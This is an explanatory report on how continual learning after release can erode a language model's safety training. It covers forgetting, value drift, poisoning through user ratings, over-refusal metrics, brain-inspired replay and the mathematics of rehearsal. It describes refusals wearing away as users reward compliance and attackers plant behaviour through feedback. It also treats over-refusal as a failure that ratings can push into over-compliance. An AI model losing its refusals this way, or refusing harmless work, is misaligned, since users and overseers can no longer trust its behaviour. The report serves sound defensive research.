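# Keeping safety training stable in AI models that keep learning from their users

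## How a released model can keep learning, and what safety training does

A large language model is a program that produces text, and nearly everything it can do depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set by training. Developers usually train the model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it, so users get the same model that the testers examined. Some developers and researchers now keep training models after release on users' conversations, edits, ratings and corrections. This is called continual learning, in which one model learns from a stream of new data over time without being retrained from scratch.

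Before release, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and to act on the developers' stated values, but later training changes the same model and can undo this. Several remedies researchers have tried come from the study of memory, particularly complementary learning systems, a theory of how brains take in new events without wiping out old knowledge.

### Weights and the ways to change them

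A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and a weight is the strength of one connection between two units. Training starts with what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as pre-training: weeks or months of work on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, during which the model practises on enormous amounts of text. The exercise is to guess the next word. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, give the score, or loss, that developers try to lower:

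L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here T is the length of the text and P is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A word with a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a word with a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

In a gradient update, the training program calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss on the current batch of text, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. The formula is θ_new = θ_old − η∇L, where θ is the weights, ∇L is the list of slopes (how quickly the loss changes as each weight changes), and η sets the size of the step. Because the calculation uses only the current batch, it has no term for preserving what the model knew about subjects missing from that batch.

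Supervised fine-tuning is the same procedure on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, each of which pairs a request with the answer the developer wants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works on the model's own answers. In the common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and updates then make high-scoring answers more likely, with a limit on how far each step may change the model's behaviour. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this method doesn't need anyone to supply a good answer, only to judge one the model has already given. This suits a released product, because users rarely write good answers themselves but often accept, reject or complain about the model's.

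Changing all the weights takes a lot of computation, so developers usually train a LoRA adapter instead. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes the method: developers freeze the original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it, giving W′ = W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 8 (B has eight columns and A has eight rows) has only 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original.

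### Four arrangements after release

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to contrast learning during deployment with the usual sequence. The ordinary CodeBot serves users for months with frozen weights, while its developers gather feedback for a second version that they will test before release. The other CodeBot updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. By month six, its weights differ from those evaluators approved. In practice, developers update such a system through checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights that they can test, release or go back to.

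Turning a conversation into training data requires judging what the user wants changed. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) divides each log entry into a task, the model's answer and the user's next message. Suppose the task is a reply to a customer and the next message is "shorter, please". The user might want all answers to be shorter, only letters to customers, or only this one. A single message can support several changes, each applying under different conditions, or no lasting change. If nobody trains the model on the correction, it has no effect once it is no longer in the text the model is given.

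Systems keep such corrections in four main ways.

The lightest method is text memory with fixed weights. The software saves notes or documents and puts the relevant ones into later prompts. A developer can delete a bad note, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a bad pattern from the weights. A model's behaviour can still change while its weights stay fixed. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that accumulated conversation can already weaken a model's guardrails within one session. Text also has limits as a way of learning. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers compared eight methods of updating a small model, Qwen3-8B, as it moved through three unrelated tasks. With GEPA, a method that rewrites only the prompt, performance on financial questions rose by almost 40% during the finance task,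 then fell nearly all the way back after the next task, biology. Only one method ended with all three scores at or above their starting level, and it changed the weights while pulling the model towards its own previous outputs. This is modest evidence because it comes from one small model and one order of tasks, but it explains why developers want to change the weights.

Periodic batch updates are the established way for a released model to keep learning. The provider collects feedback, trains a new version centrally and releases it. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the interval between releases at weeks to months. This leaves time for a full round of tests before each release. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such releases from their definition of continual learning because a developer has to decide on each one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues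 (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, include them because every round of updating may erode what earlier rounds established. This broader definition is more useful for studying what happens to safety training, since losing a refusal matters just as much when the update was planned.

A model shared by all users can be updated every few hours. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, can replace the model behind its Composer agent as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Updates are this frequent because many reinforcement-learning methods work best on on-policy data, meaning data produced by the current version of the model, and each update makes the last batch of conversations slightly out of date. All testing has to fit between updates, and a bad update that testing misses reaches every user.

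The last arrangement gives each user a separate adapter. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a system that rewrites AI-edited prose in the user's own style. It freezes the base model and trains and stores only the adapter. A harmful change then affects only one user, and deleting the adapter removes it. Storing an adapter for every user takes a lot of space, however. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) examined a standard set-up that needs 4.19 million numbers per user, or more than eight terabytes for a million users at two bytes per number. Much of what these adapters store is common across users. A set of 32 directions, learned from one group of users and making up 0.8% of the available dimensions, captured 54% to 68% of other users' adapter changes (measured by their squared size). Sui and colleagues therefore share most of the adapter across users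 and fit only eight numbers to each person.

Testing is the harder problem with private adapters, because a provider with a million adapters has a million slightly different models to test. Freezing the base weights W does not protect the refusals in any of them, because each model's answers depend on W + BA, where BA is the adapter's change to the weights.

### What safety training leaves in the weights

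Safety training uses the same methods as the rest of training. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical data set: prompts that testers wrote to provoke bad behaviour, examples of refusals, and dialogues that follow the developer's policies. Developers fine-tune the model on this material, reward answers that people judge safe, or do both. The aim is for the model to refuse harmful requests and still help with ordinary ones.

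In their formal version, the provider first trains on the safety data and arrives at weights θ_safe. A customer then supplies new data, and the provider wants new weights θ* that do well on it while keeping the loss on the safety data about the same: L_safe(θ*) ≈ L_safe(θ_safe). Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only L_user, the loss on the customer's data. L_user has no term for refusals, so fine-tuning can change any weight that refusals depend on if doing so helps with the customer's task.

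Developers cannot simply lock the weights that matter for safety, because neural networks do not keep them separate from the weights that matter for capabilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says there is no "firewall" between the two. Networks spread what they learn over many weights, and each weight serves many purposes. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), which describes training a model on twenty facts one after another, notes that each update acts on weights that earlier updates have already changed. A safety lesson that developers taught only once, before release, is therefore exposed to every later update. Only experiments can measure how much damage this does.

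### Forgetting, value drift and poisoning

Later learning can spoil safety training in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to break into a neighbour's house may refuse less reliably after training on school mathematics problems, even though none of the problems contradicts the refusal or mentions houses. The mathematics training can change weights that the refusal depended on.

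Value drift occurs when the new reward favours different behaviour from what safety training taught. For example, CodeBot declines a request about a software vulnerability, and the user replies that they are a security professional doing authorised testing. Most people who write this are telling the truth, and they are pleased when the model then helps. If the reward tracks user satisfaction, helping is rewarded more than refusing, and over thousands of conversations the model refuses less and less. This happens without an attacker, while the learning rule works as intended. Showing the model its old safety examples again may fix forgetting, but in value drift those examples conflict with the new reward, and somebody has to decide which should take priority.

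Data poisoning "alters data or feedback so that the model learns attacker-preferred behavior" (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026). For instance, a person might keep giving high ratings to answers that contain a particular falsehood. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that an ordinary user can make lasting changes to a model's behaviour with prompts and ratings alone, although ratings only encourage or discourage what the model already does. A few hundred examples were enough, even when honest feedback diluted them.

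All three can look alike on a safety test, since each may result in a model that carries out a request it used to refuse. To tell them apart, developers need a record of what the model learned from.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Researchers commonly measure the damage with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out. The rate depends on which requests are in the test and on who or what judges the answers, so rates can be compared only within the same test. A model can also reach a rate of zero by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

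The companion measure is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Testers report the share of these lookalikes that the model refuses. Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 harmful requests and 200 lookalikes, and it carries out 10 of the harmful ones and refuses 20 of the lookalikes. Its attack success rate is 5% and its over-refusal rate is 10%. If an update changes these to 2% and 40%, the model looks safer by attack success rate alone, but the update has mainly made it more likely to refuse. If the rates instead rise to 20% and 30%, the model has become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, because a change in general caution could not raise both.

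A high score on the new task does not show whether a model refuses harmless requests, because a model can solve mathematics problems and still refuse to discuss frozen computer processes. If the model learns from its users, there is a further reason to report both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. Users rate pointless refusals badly, so a model that refuses too often can learn from those ratings to comply too often.

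### The case for letting released models learn

Despite these risks, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the fullest recent case against keeping every released model frozen, in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. They call the usual practice of freezing a model after training "train-then-fix". Their argument concerns "measurable deployment", where a system has limited capacity and resources but still receives a reward signal after release. They argue that the world is too complicated for such a system to find a policy that stays best everywhere, so a system that ignores the signal gives up performance it could have had. They accept that some problems need no further learning, and give the example of a draughts (checkers) program that has provably solved the game.

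They give four reasons why the world a system encounters will change after training. The system's own actions change its users, as when a recommender shapes what people like. Outside conditions shift with the seasons or the market. The people in charge change their goals, including their safety rules. Finally, the system encounters things that no training set contained.

In a toy experiment that illustrates the argument, a program learns to hold a hinged rod upright while simulated rust stiffens the joint over 250,000 steps. Copies frozen every 30,000 steps get worse at the task as friction grows, while the version that keeps learning still holds the rod up. Without rust, a frozen copy from late in training does as well as the learner. In commercial use, Lyft's system for matching riders with drivers, which learned from the outcomes of its own matches, brought in over $30 million of extra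 revenue a year, and Cursor's code-completion model showed 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. These results are good reasons to believe that learning after release makes products better, but they have no bearing on whether a model keeps its refusals, and ride matching doesn't involve refusals at all.

Behdin and colleagues address the safety objection that developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before anyone relies on it. They reply that fixed policies either degrade unsafely as the world changes or need human intervention, which carries its own risks, and that a model able to learn could adopt new safety rules without retraining from scratch. They also want developers to monitor the learner constantly and keep a fallback policy ready. Their reply is strong where the danger comes from a model being out of date. A frozen coding model will keep recommending a library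 after someone has found a security flaw in it, and attackers invent new wordings that old refusals do not cover.

The case for learning from user feedback is much weaker for the core of safety training. Behdin and colleagues argue for it only where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted". Whether a programmer keeps a suggested line of code is a fair sign that the line was useful. But when a model refuses a dangerous request, the rating comes from the person who wanted the dangerous answer, so it is a less trustworthy sign of whether the model was right to refuse.

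## What studies of the brain and of small networks show about forgetting and replay

Psychologists discovered catastrophic forgetting in the late 1980s while using small neural networks to model human memory. The networks forgot in a way that people rarely do, and attempts to explain the difference led to the theory of complementary learning systems.

### The first forgetting experiments

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews the early work. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got all of them right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that include a two, none of which contradicts the sums it had already learned. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by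 the fifteenth.

Their other experiment copied a standard test of human memory. People learn a list of word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel, and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as locomotive–banana. Once their recall of the second list stops improving, people can still recall more than half of the first. The network lost nearly all of the first list before it got a single item on the second one right, even though part of its input indicated which list was being tested. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff reported the same kind of loss on similar tasks, using several types of network and inputs of different sizes, so the effect was not limited to one design.

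How severe the forgetting looks depends on how it is measured. These experimenters counted an item as forgotten if any part of the network's output was too far from the right answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material. It often relearned the material very quickly, even when it seemed by the first measure to have forgotten everything. Later researchers found cases of more severe loss. Similarly, a safety-trained model that has stopped refusing may need only a little retraining or a great deal, and a developer cannot find out which by testing its answers alone.

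French traces the problem to the shared weights that also allow networks to generalise. If two items use many of the same weights, learning about one helps with the other but can also damage what the network knows about it. He tried to reduce the overlap by making fewer units respond to each item. This reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many items, but networks with such sparse patterns generalise less well to new examples. McRae and Hetherington had more success with pretraining. After they trained a network on random samples from a highly regular subject, it could learn new items in that subject without catastrophic interference, presumably because the new items resembled what it already knew.

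### A fast store and a slow learner

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, treated the networks' failure as a clue to how the brain is organised. They began with the effects of damage to the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobes. Surgeons had removed large parts of it from both sides of a patient known as HM's brain. Afterwards he had great difficulty forming new memories and had lost those from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories and his intelligence seemed intact. Kim and Fanselow (1992) found a similar pattern in rats. They gave each rat 15 pairings of a tone and an electric shock and damaged its hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. Rats that had the operation after one day showed hardly any fear of the place where they had been shocked, and the longer the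 delay, the more fear remained. Over those four weeks the memory had come to depend less on the hippocampus.

According to the theory, the hippocampus immediately stores a compressed version of each new event by making large changes to its own connections. Only a few of its neurons respond to any one event, so even similar events leave patterns that overlap very little. Researchers call this pattern separation. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016), which revises the theory, illustrates it with five input units and ten detectors, one for each possible pair of inputs. A detector switches on only if both of its inputs are active. If two events activate three inputs each and share two of them, their inputs overlap by 67%. Each event switches on three detectors, but the two events share only one, so the overlap falls to 33%.

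The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, represents similar things with overlapping patterns, so that much of what a person knows about robins also applies to sparrows. It has to learn slowly, because a large change made for one item would disturb its neighbours. McClelland and colleagues add a statistical reason. Suppose the strength of a connection, w, should settle at the average of some quantity x that varies from one experience to the next. A simple learning rule is

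w_new = w_old + ε(x − w_old)

where ε is the learning rate. If ε is 1, the latest experience replaces everything before it. If ε is 0.01, the latest experience counts for 1% and w reflects roughly the last hundred or so. Slow learning therefore gives a better picture of what is generally true, but it is useless for remembering where you saw a lion this morning.

Replay connects the two systems. During rest, sleep or recollection, the hippocampus reactivates a stored event and recreates its pattern in the neocortex, which adjusts its connections a little each time. Between these repetitions, older experiences are also remembered or encountered again, so the neocortex learns the new event together with what it already knows. McClelland and colleagues call this interleaved learning. After enough repetitions, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

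Meanwhile the hippocampal trace is fading. If S_h is its strength and S_c is the strength of the memory in the neocortex, the theory's simplest version is

S_h(t) = S_h(0)e^(−D_h t)

ΔS_c = C·S_h(1 − S_c) − D_c·S_c

Here D_h and D_c are the rates at which the two traces decay, and C is the rate of consolidation. When McClelland and colleagues fitted the equations to experiments, the hippocampal trace took about three days to halve in rats that had learned a food preference from another rat, two weeks in Kim and Fanselow's rats, and nearly two years in people remembering old television programmes. The equations have five adjustable numbers for each experiment, so a good fit only weakly supports them. But they do show that when replay is slow, a memory can fade before the brain has replayed it often enough to store it in the neocortex. Details that no other experience repeats are the most likely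 to be lost.

### Teaching a network about penguins

McClelland and colleagues demonstrated interleaving with a network, designed by David Rumelhart, that learned facts about living things. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", it had to produce the correct completions, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". After 500 passes through facts about trees, flowers, birds and fish, the network had grouped the two birds close together and the animals apart from the plants. The researchers then added only the fact that a sparrow is a bird, mixed in with the old material, and the network also answered other questions about sparrows correctly.

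They then taught the trained network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. In one version they presented the penguin facts alone, repeatedly. In the other they added them to the full set of facts and kept training on all of them. The network learned the penguin facts faster when it saw them alone, but it began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since that description fits fish, but its answers about other birds became much worse. With interleaving, the network needed more presentations of the penguin facts but learned them with hardly any damage to the rest.

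The learning rate was the same in both versions, so small steps were not enough to protect the old knowledge, and the old facts had to stay in the training. The original theory is vague about how the brain does this. In their simulations of memory loss, McClelland and colleagues treated the hippocampus as a source of training examples and did not model it directly. They assumed that older experiences kept recurring at a steady rate, because nobody had data on how much the hippocampus contributes to their return.

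Replaying everything a brain or a model has ever learned would be impractical. The penguin experiment mostly damaged what the network knew about the penguin's relatives, which suggests replaying mainly the old items that resemble the new one. Kumaran and colleagues list this as one possibility for the brain and leave the question open. Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton tested the idea in image classifiers in 2022 and called it similarity-weighted interleaved learning. They chose old examples according to their similarity to the new class, and kept accuracy close to that of full interleaving with far fewer old examples. By the same reasoning, a developer who trains a model on computer security questions might replay mainly its refusals about hacking. But the relevant similarity is between patterns inside the network, so a person choosing examples by subject could miss a refusal that shares weights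 with the new material for no obvious reason.

### Replay in sleeping animals

The best-known evidence for replay comes from a 1994 study in which Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at once before, during and after a rat explored an enclosure. Neurons whose firing was correlated during exploration stayed correlated afterwards, while the rat rested or slept in a different apparatus. These correlations were absent during sleep before the exploration, so they came from the experience rather than fixed wiring. However, the recordings covered only the hippocampus, and McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct evidence that the neocortex recreated the activity.

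Later evidence has filled part of this gap. Kumaran and colleagues describe replay in rodents as running about 20 times faster than the original experience, so the brain can repeat one event many times in a single sleep. Replay tends to coincide with changes in neocortical activity. It occurs during brief bursts of hippocampal activity called sharp-wave ripples, and disrupting these ripples in rats impaired consolidation. In mice that had just learned to fear a place, researchers used light to block the output of the hippocampal region where the ripples begin, which reduced the ripples and also impaired consolidation.

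These interventions are stronger evidence than recordings because they show that stopping the ripples impairs memory. But they interrupt a whole burst of activity rather than the replay of one chosen memory, and they test only how well an animal keeps what it has just learned. The network simulations remain the clearest demonstration that replay also protects older knowledge from new learning. Replay does not copy experience exactly. Rats' brains replay routes through places they have seen but never visited, join pieces of old routes into shortcuts, and favour routes that pass through rewarded places.

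Animals and people sometimes forget much as deep networks do, so *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) may overstate the contrast when it holds that the networks "almost completely lack" the human ability to learn continually. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8. When the experimenters switched back to 40 seconds, the rats took as long to adjust as they had for the first switch, with no sign that the earlier training helped. Rats that had learned both intervals over the same period could later switch quickly between them. Rats have both a hippocampus and a neocortex, but these two systems did not prevent the loss without mixed practice. Human volunteers in *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* showed catastrophic interference between movement tasks under some conditions and seemed immune under others. Parisi,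 Kemker and colleagues (2018), in *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks*, cite further human studies in which it can occur.

### Rehearsal without the old examples

Machines can store old experiences exactly, and for some tasks this works very well. The program that first reached human-level scores across many Atari video games kept a replay buffer of recent play and trained on random samples of it. Kumaran and colleagues report that without replay, its performance fell to 30% or less of the usual level. But old examples may be unavailable, or there may be too many to keep.

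In 1995, after exploring ordinary rehearsal in networks like Ratcliff's, Anthony Robins proposed a way round this called pseudo-rehearsal. Before training on anything new, the program feeds random inputs to the network and records its outputs. It then mixes these pairs into the new training data. The inputs may be meaningless, but the pairs record how the network responds to them, so training on them keeps its overall behaviour roughly the same.

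In the modern version, called generative replay, one network learns to produce realistic inputs and another supplies the answers. Zhou, Yeung and Schapiro (2023), in *Self-recovery of memory via generative replay*, trained the standard version on a series of image tasks and then let it train only on its own generated examples, as a rough equivalent of sleep. Its accuracy did not change, because it was learning the answers it already gave. They also built a different network that produces the image and its label together. On handwritten digits, the same offline period raised this network's accuracy by between 3 and 24 percentage points, depending on how much information it was given during testing about which task it was facing. In two of the three set-ups, they had left out replay during the original learning so that there would be some damage to repair.

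In safety training, self-generated examples can preserve the refusals a model still makes, but in the standard version of the method they cannot restore those it has lost. If the model has begun to comply with some harmful requests, replaying its own answers to those requests will preserve the compliance. A developer would therefore want the answers to come from a version of the model whose behaviour testers had approved.

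In *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems*, Jun, Marupudi and colleagues (2025) built a fuller imitation of the theory. One part of their model learns the general appearance of handwritten digits, and the other stores compressed codes for about 5% of the images it has seen. They trained the model on the ten digits two at a time and, after the first pair, mixed new images with images recreated from the stored codes. A separate classifier then checked whether the digits the model drew were correct. The model scored 89.71%, compared with 67.75% for a similar network without replay and 95.55% for one trained on all ten digits together. An even mix of new and recreated images worked best, and too much replay hurt performance as well as too little. These results support the theory as a way to design neural networks, but learning ten digits is far simpler than deciding which requests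 to refuse.

### Which memories to replay, and how often

A 2007 experiment by Tse and colleagues challenged the original theory's claim that new knowledge must enter the neocortex slowly. They trained rats over several weeks to associate six food flavours with six places in an arena. The rats could then learn two new flavour–place pairs from a single exposure to each, and still remembered the pairs after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats given new pairs in an unfamiliar arena did not learn them this quickly.

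Kumaran and colleagues explain the result with the network from the penguin experiment. The network quickly learned about a new bird that flies, without disturbing its existing knowledge. When the new bird swam instead of flying, learning was slow and needed interleaving, although the learning rate was again the same. They therefore amended the theory to require slow neocortical learning only when new information conflicts with existing knowledge. By the same reasoning, an update that fits a model's existing habits may do little harm, but one that causes value drift conflicts with those habits, as the penguin did with the network's knowledge of birds, and has the greatest need for old examples to be mixed in.

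In their other revision, Kumaran and colleagues propose that the hippocampus gives extra replay to events that are surprising, rewarding or frightening. If the brain replayed experiences in proportion to how often they happened, a child who had met a hundred friendly dogs and one vicious one would learn almost nothing from the vicious one. There is good evidence in rodents that replay favours rewarded places, but the broader proposal is still a hypothesis. The idea suits safety training because dangerous requests are a small share of what users send, and a model that rehearsed everything equally would learn little from them. Kumaran and colleagues also suggest that the process can go wrong in post-traumatic stress disorder, where repeated reactivation may turn one terrible experience into a dominant memory.

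Too much consolidation can be harmful even in less extreme cases. Some memories seem to depend on the hippocampus indefinitely, which the standard theory does not explain. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue that this is useful. Every experience contains some regularities that will hold in future and some accidents that won't. If the hippocampus keeps replaying the same few experiences, the neocortex eventually learns the accidents too and makes worse predictions about new situations, a problem known as overfitting. In their model, the best policy is to consolidate a memory only as far as this improves generalisation and to leave the unpredictable remainder in the hippocampus.

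Janelia, the research campus where several of the authors worked, reports that the model reproduced experimental results that the classical view could not. It also says researchers had not yet tested the model's predictions about how far a given memory will consolidate. McClelland, who was not involved, told Nautilus that the model dealt with aspects of generalisation that his own group had not considered in the 1990s. If the argument is right, rehearsing a small fixed set of refusals at every update could teach an AI model the wording of those particular requests instead of what makes them dangerous, which would lead to over-refusal.

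### What carries over to language models

The mechanism of forgetting in small networks applies well to language models, which also learn by small gradient steps on shared weights. McClelland and colleagues' argument for mixing old and new examples applies to any system that learns this way.

Forgetting may be less severe in language models than in these small networks. McCloskey and Cohen's network had learned 17 sums when the new training started, whereas a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and McRae and Hetherington's result gives some reason to expect pretraining to soften the interference. Experiments on language models are needed to measure how much it does so for refusals. Engineering versions of the biology also simplify it. *Learning and consolidation across memory systems in brains and machines* cites growing evidence against a simple split between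 a fast hippocampus and a slow neocortex, so the case for a two-speed design in a language model has to rest on its results rather than its likeness to the brain.

Brains and developers also choose what to replay in very different ways. In animal studies, which involve mazes, food and electric shocks, the brain's selection seems to depend on reward, novelty and fear. A developer can keep exact copies of approved safety examples and decide how often to replay each one. Copying the brain's preference for rewarded events could be harmful if the reward came from users' ratings, because the model would then rehearse the answers users liked best.

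The theory is about how a system keeps what it has learned, whether or not what it learned is right. Replay would strengthen a falsehood planted by an attacker just as it strengthens a sound refusal. In the penguin experiment, the researchers knew which facts about birds were true before training began. Developers who rehearse safety examples have to decide for themselves which examples are correct, and check them again whenever their rules change.

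## What mathematical analysis shows about forgetting and rehearsal

Mixing old facts with new ones worked in the penguin experiment because one set of weights could fit them all. For a model that learns from its users, such a set of weights may not exist, since some users will reward answers that its safety examples rule out. Mathematicians can distinguish these two cases exactly in models small enough to solve by hand. Their results explain how forgetting happens and what rehearsal can repair, but don't predict how much a particular language model will forget.

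### When two gradients conflict

Call the gradient of the loss on the safety examples g_old and the gradient on the users' data g_new. An update on the users' data changes the weights by −η g_new. If the step is small, the loss on the safety examples becomes approximately

L_old(θ − η g_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product g_old · g_new is the product of the two slopes for each weight, added up over all the weights. The update also lowers the loss on the safety examples when the dot product is positive, but raises it when the dot product is negative, because the gradients conflict. For example, if g_old is (2, 1) and g_new is (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, and a step with η = 0.01 raises the safety loss by about 0.01.

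Rehearsal adds the old gradient to the update. If the safety examples have relative weight r, their loss changes by −η(g_old · g_new + r|g_old|²), where |g_old|² is the sum of the squared slopes, here 5. Any r above 0.2 would stop the safety loss from rising at this step. (Gradient projection, another remedy, removes the conflicting part of the update instead.)

The formula does not capture how the damage starts. If a model has learned its safety examples perfectly, their loss is at its minimum, so g_old is zero and the formula predicts no harm from any update. The initial harm comes from the next term in the approximation, which depends on curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Once an update has moved the weights off the minimum, g_old is no longer zero and the gradients can conflict.

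### Two weights and two requests

Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. An output of 1 means "refuse" and 0 means "help". The model has learned the weights (1, 0), so it outputs 1 on a harmful request, (1, 0). Its developer now trains it to output 0 on a user's harmless request, (0.8, 0.6), which partly resembles the harmful one.

The loss is half the squared error. On the user's request the model outputs 0.8 when it should output 0, and the gradient is the error times the input: 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48). A single step with η = 1 removes the error:

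(1, 0) − (0.64, 0.48) = (0.36, −0.48)

The output on the user's request is now 0.36 × 0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6 = 0, as intended. The output on the harmful request has fallen from 1 to 0.36, although nobody trained the model to change it.

Smaller steps lead to the same final weights and show how the conflict develops. With η = 0.1, g_old is zero at the first step, and the update moves the weights to (0.936, −0.048). At the second step, g_old is (−0.064, 0) and g_new is (0.576, 0.432). Their dot product is about −0.037, so the gradients now conflict.

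Rehearsing the harmful request alongside the user's solves the problem. Both outputs are right if w₁ = 1 and 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0, which gives weights of (1, −4/3). With enough steps, rehearsal reaches these weights for any positive weighting of the harmful request relative to the user's. Training on the user's request alone does not reach them, because gradient descent stops at the nearest weights that fit that request. Those are 0.8 away from the starting point, while the weights that fit both requests are 1.33 away. Alternating between the two requests also works, but slowly. After successive rounds of training on the user's request, the error on the harmful one is 0.64, 0.41 and 0.26.

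Now suppose the users' data has a target of 0 on the harmful request itself. No weights can output both 0 and 1 on the same input. Training minimises ½w₁² + ½r(w₁ − 1)², and the lowest point is at

w₁ = r/(1 + r)

With r = 0.1 the output is about 0.09, so the refusal has almost gone. With r = 1 it is 0.5. Keeping it at 0.9 takes r = 9, which leaves the users' data with a tenth of the total weight. Rehearsal can therefore remove interference, where compatible lessons disturb each other through shared parameters. When the lessons contradict each other, rehearsal can only produce a compromise between them, which the developer sets by choosing r.

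When two examples nearly contradict each other, rehearsal can fit both perfectly and still leave a refusal that is easy to evade. Suppose the user's harmless request were (0.995, 0.1), almost identical to the harmful request (1, 0). Weights that handle both would still exist, but w₂ would have to be about −10, so an attacker could get past the refusal by changing the harmful request to (1, 0.1).

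### How much old behaviour a given share of rehearsal keeps

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, derive the same ratio differently. Their model can already perform both an old behaviour, which it produces with probability β, and a new one, which it produces with probability 1 − β. In the simplest case, where the two behaviours have no outputs in common, supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone minimises log(1/(1 − β)), which is lowest at β = 0. The old behaviour therefore disappears, even though the model could still perform it perfectly. If a share λ of the training examples show the old behaviour, β settles at λ. A relative weight of 0.1 is a share of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, as before.

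The analysis also covers on-policy reinforcement learning that pulls the model towards a target containing a share α of the old behaviour. In this case, β settles at α without any replay. Replay still helps by preventing small batches from leaving out the old behaviour by chance. But this protection depends on the developer including the old behaviour in the target, and a reward that comes only from users who dislike refusals would not include it.

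The mathematical model represents behaviours but not requests, so it cannot show an AI learning to refuse one request and answer another. Old and new behaviours always compete for the same probability, so the model describes contradiction well but overestimates interference.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, include the requests. They consider a developer who adds safety data with weight r to a customer's fine-tuning data. They proved that the part of the safety loss due to the customer's data shrinks in proportion to 1/r. Other terms remain however large r is, if the rehearsed safety data differs from the original. The cost to the customer's task is at most

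r × Σ D(x) · KL(safety answers to x, customer's answers to x)

The sum covers only requests x that occur in both data sets. D(x) is how common x is in the safety data, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the two data sets share no requests, or agree on the ones they share, the bound is zero. This matches the two-weight example, but the proof assumes that the model can represent all the desired answers and that training finds the best weights.

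Chen and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama-2-7B. In place of real safety data, they used Orca, a set of general instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The model lost less of the new skill when fine-tuned on code edits, which overlap little with Orca, than when fine-tuned on another set of general instructions. Rehearsing a substitute for Orca worked better with answers from GPT-4 than with an older model's answers to the same questions. These results support the role of overlap, but they provide little evidence about refusals because Orca mostly contains ordinary tasks.

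### Long sequences of compatible tasks

Training a model on tasks one after another can make it forget most of them, even when one set of weights could solve them all. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) studied linear models with more weights than any task needs. Training continues on each task until its error is zero, which moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it, as in the two-weight example. They define forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far.

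For two tasks, Evron and colleagues proved that no forgetting occurs, whatever the correct answers are, if every angle between the tasks' input directions is 0° or 90°, meaning that the tasks use either the same directions or unrelated ones. After one pass through both tasks, forgetting can be worst at 45°. The harmful and harmless requests in the example are 37° apart. Very similar tasks do less damage in this analysis because it limits the size of the weights that solve all the tasks, which rules out solutions like the −10 above.

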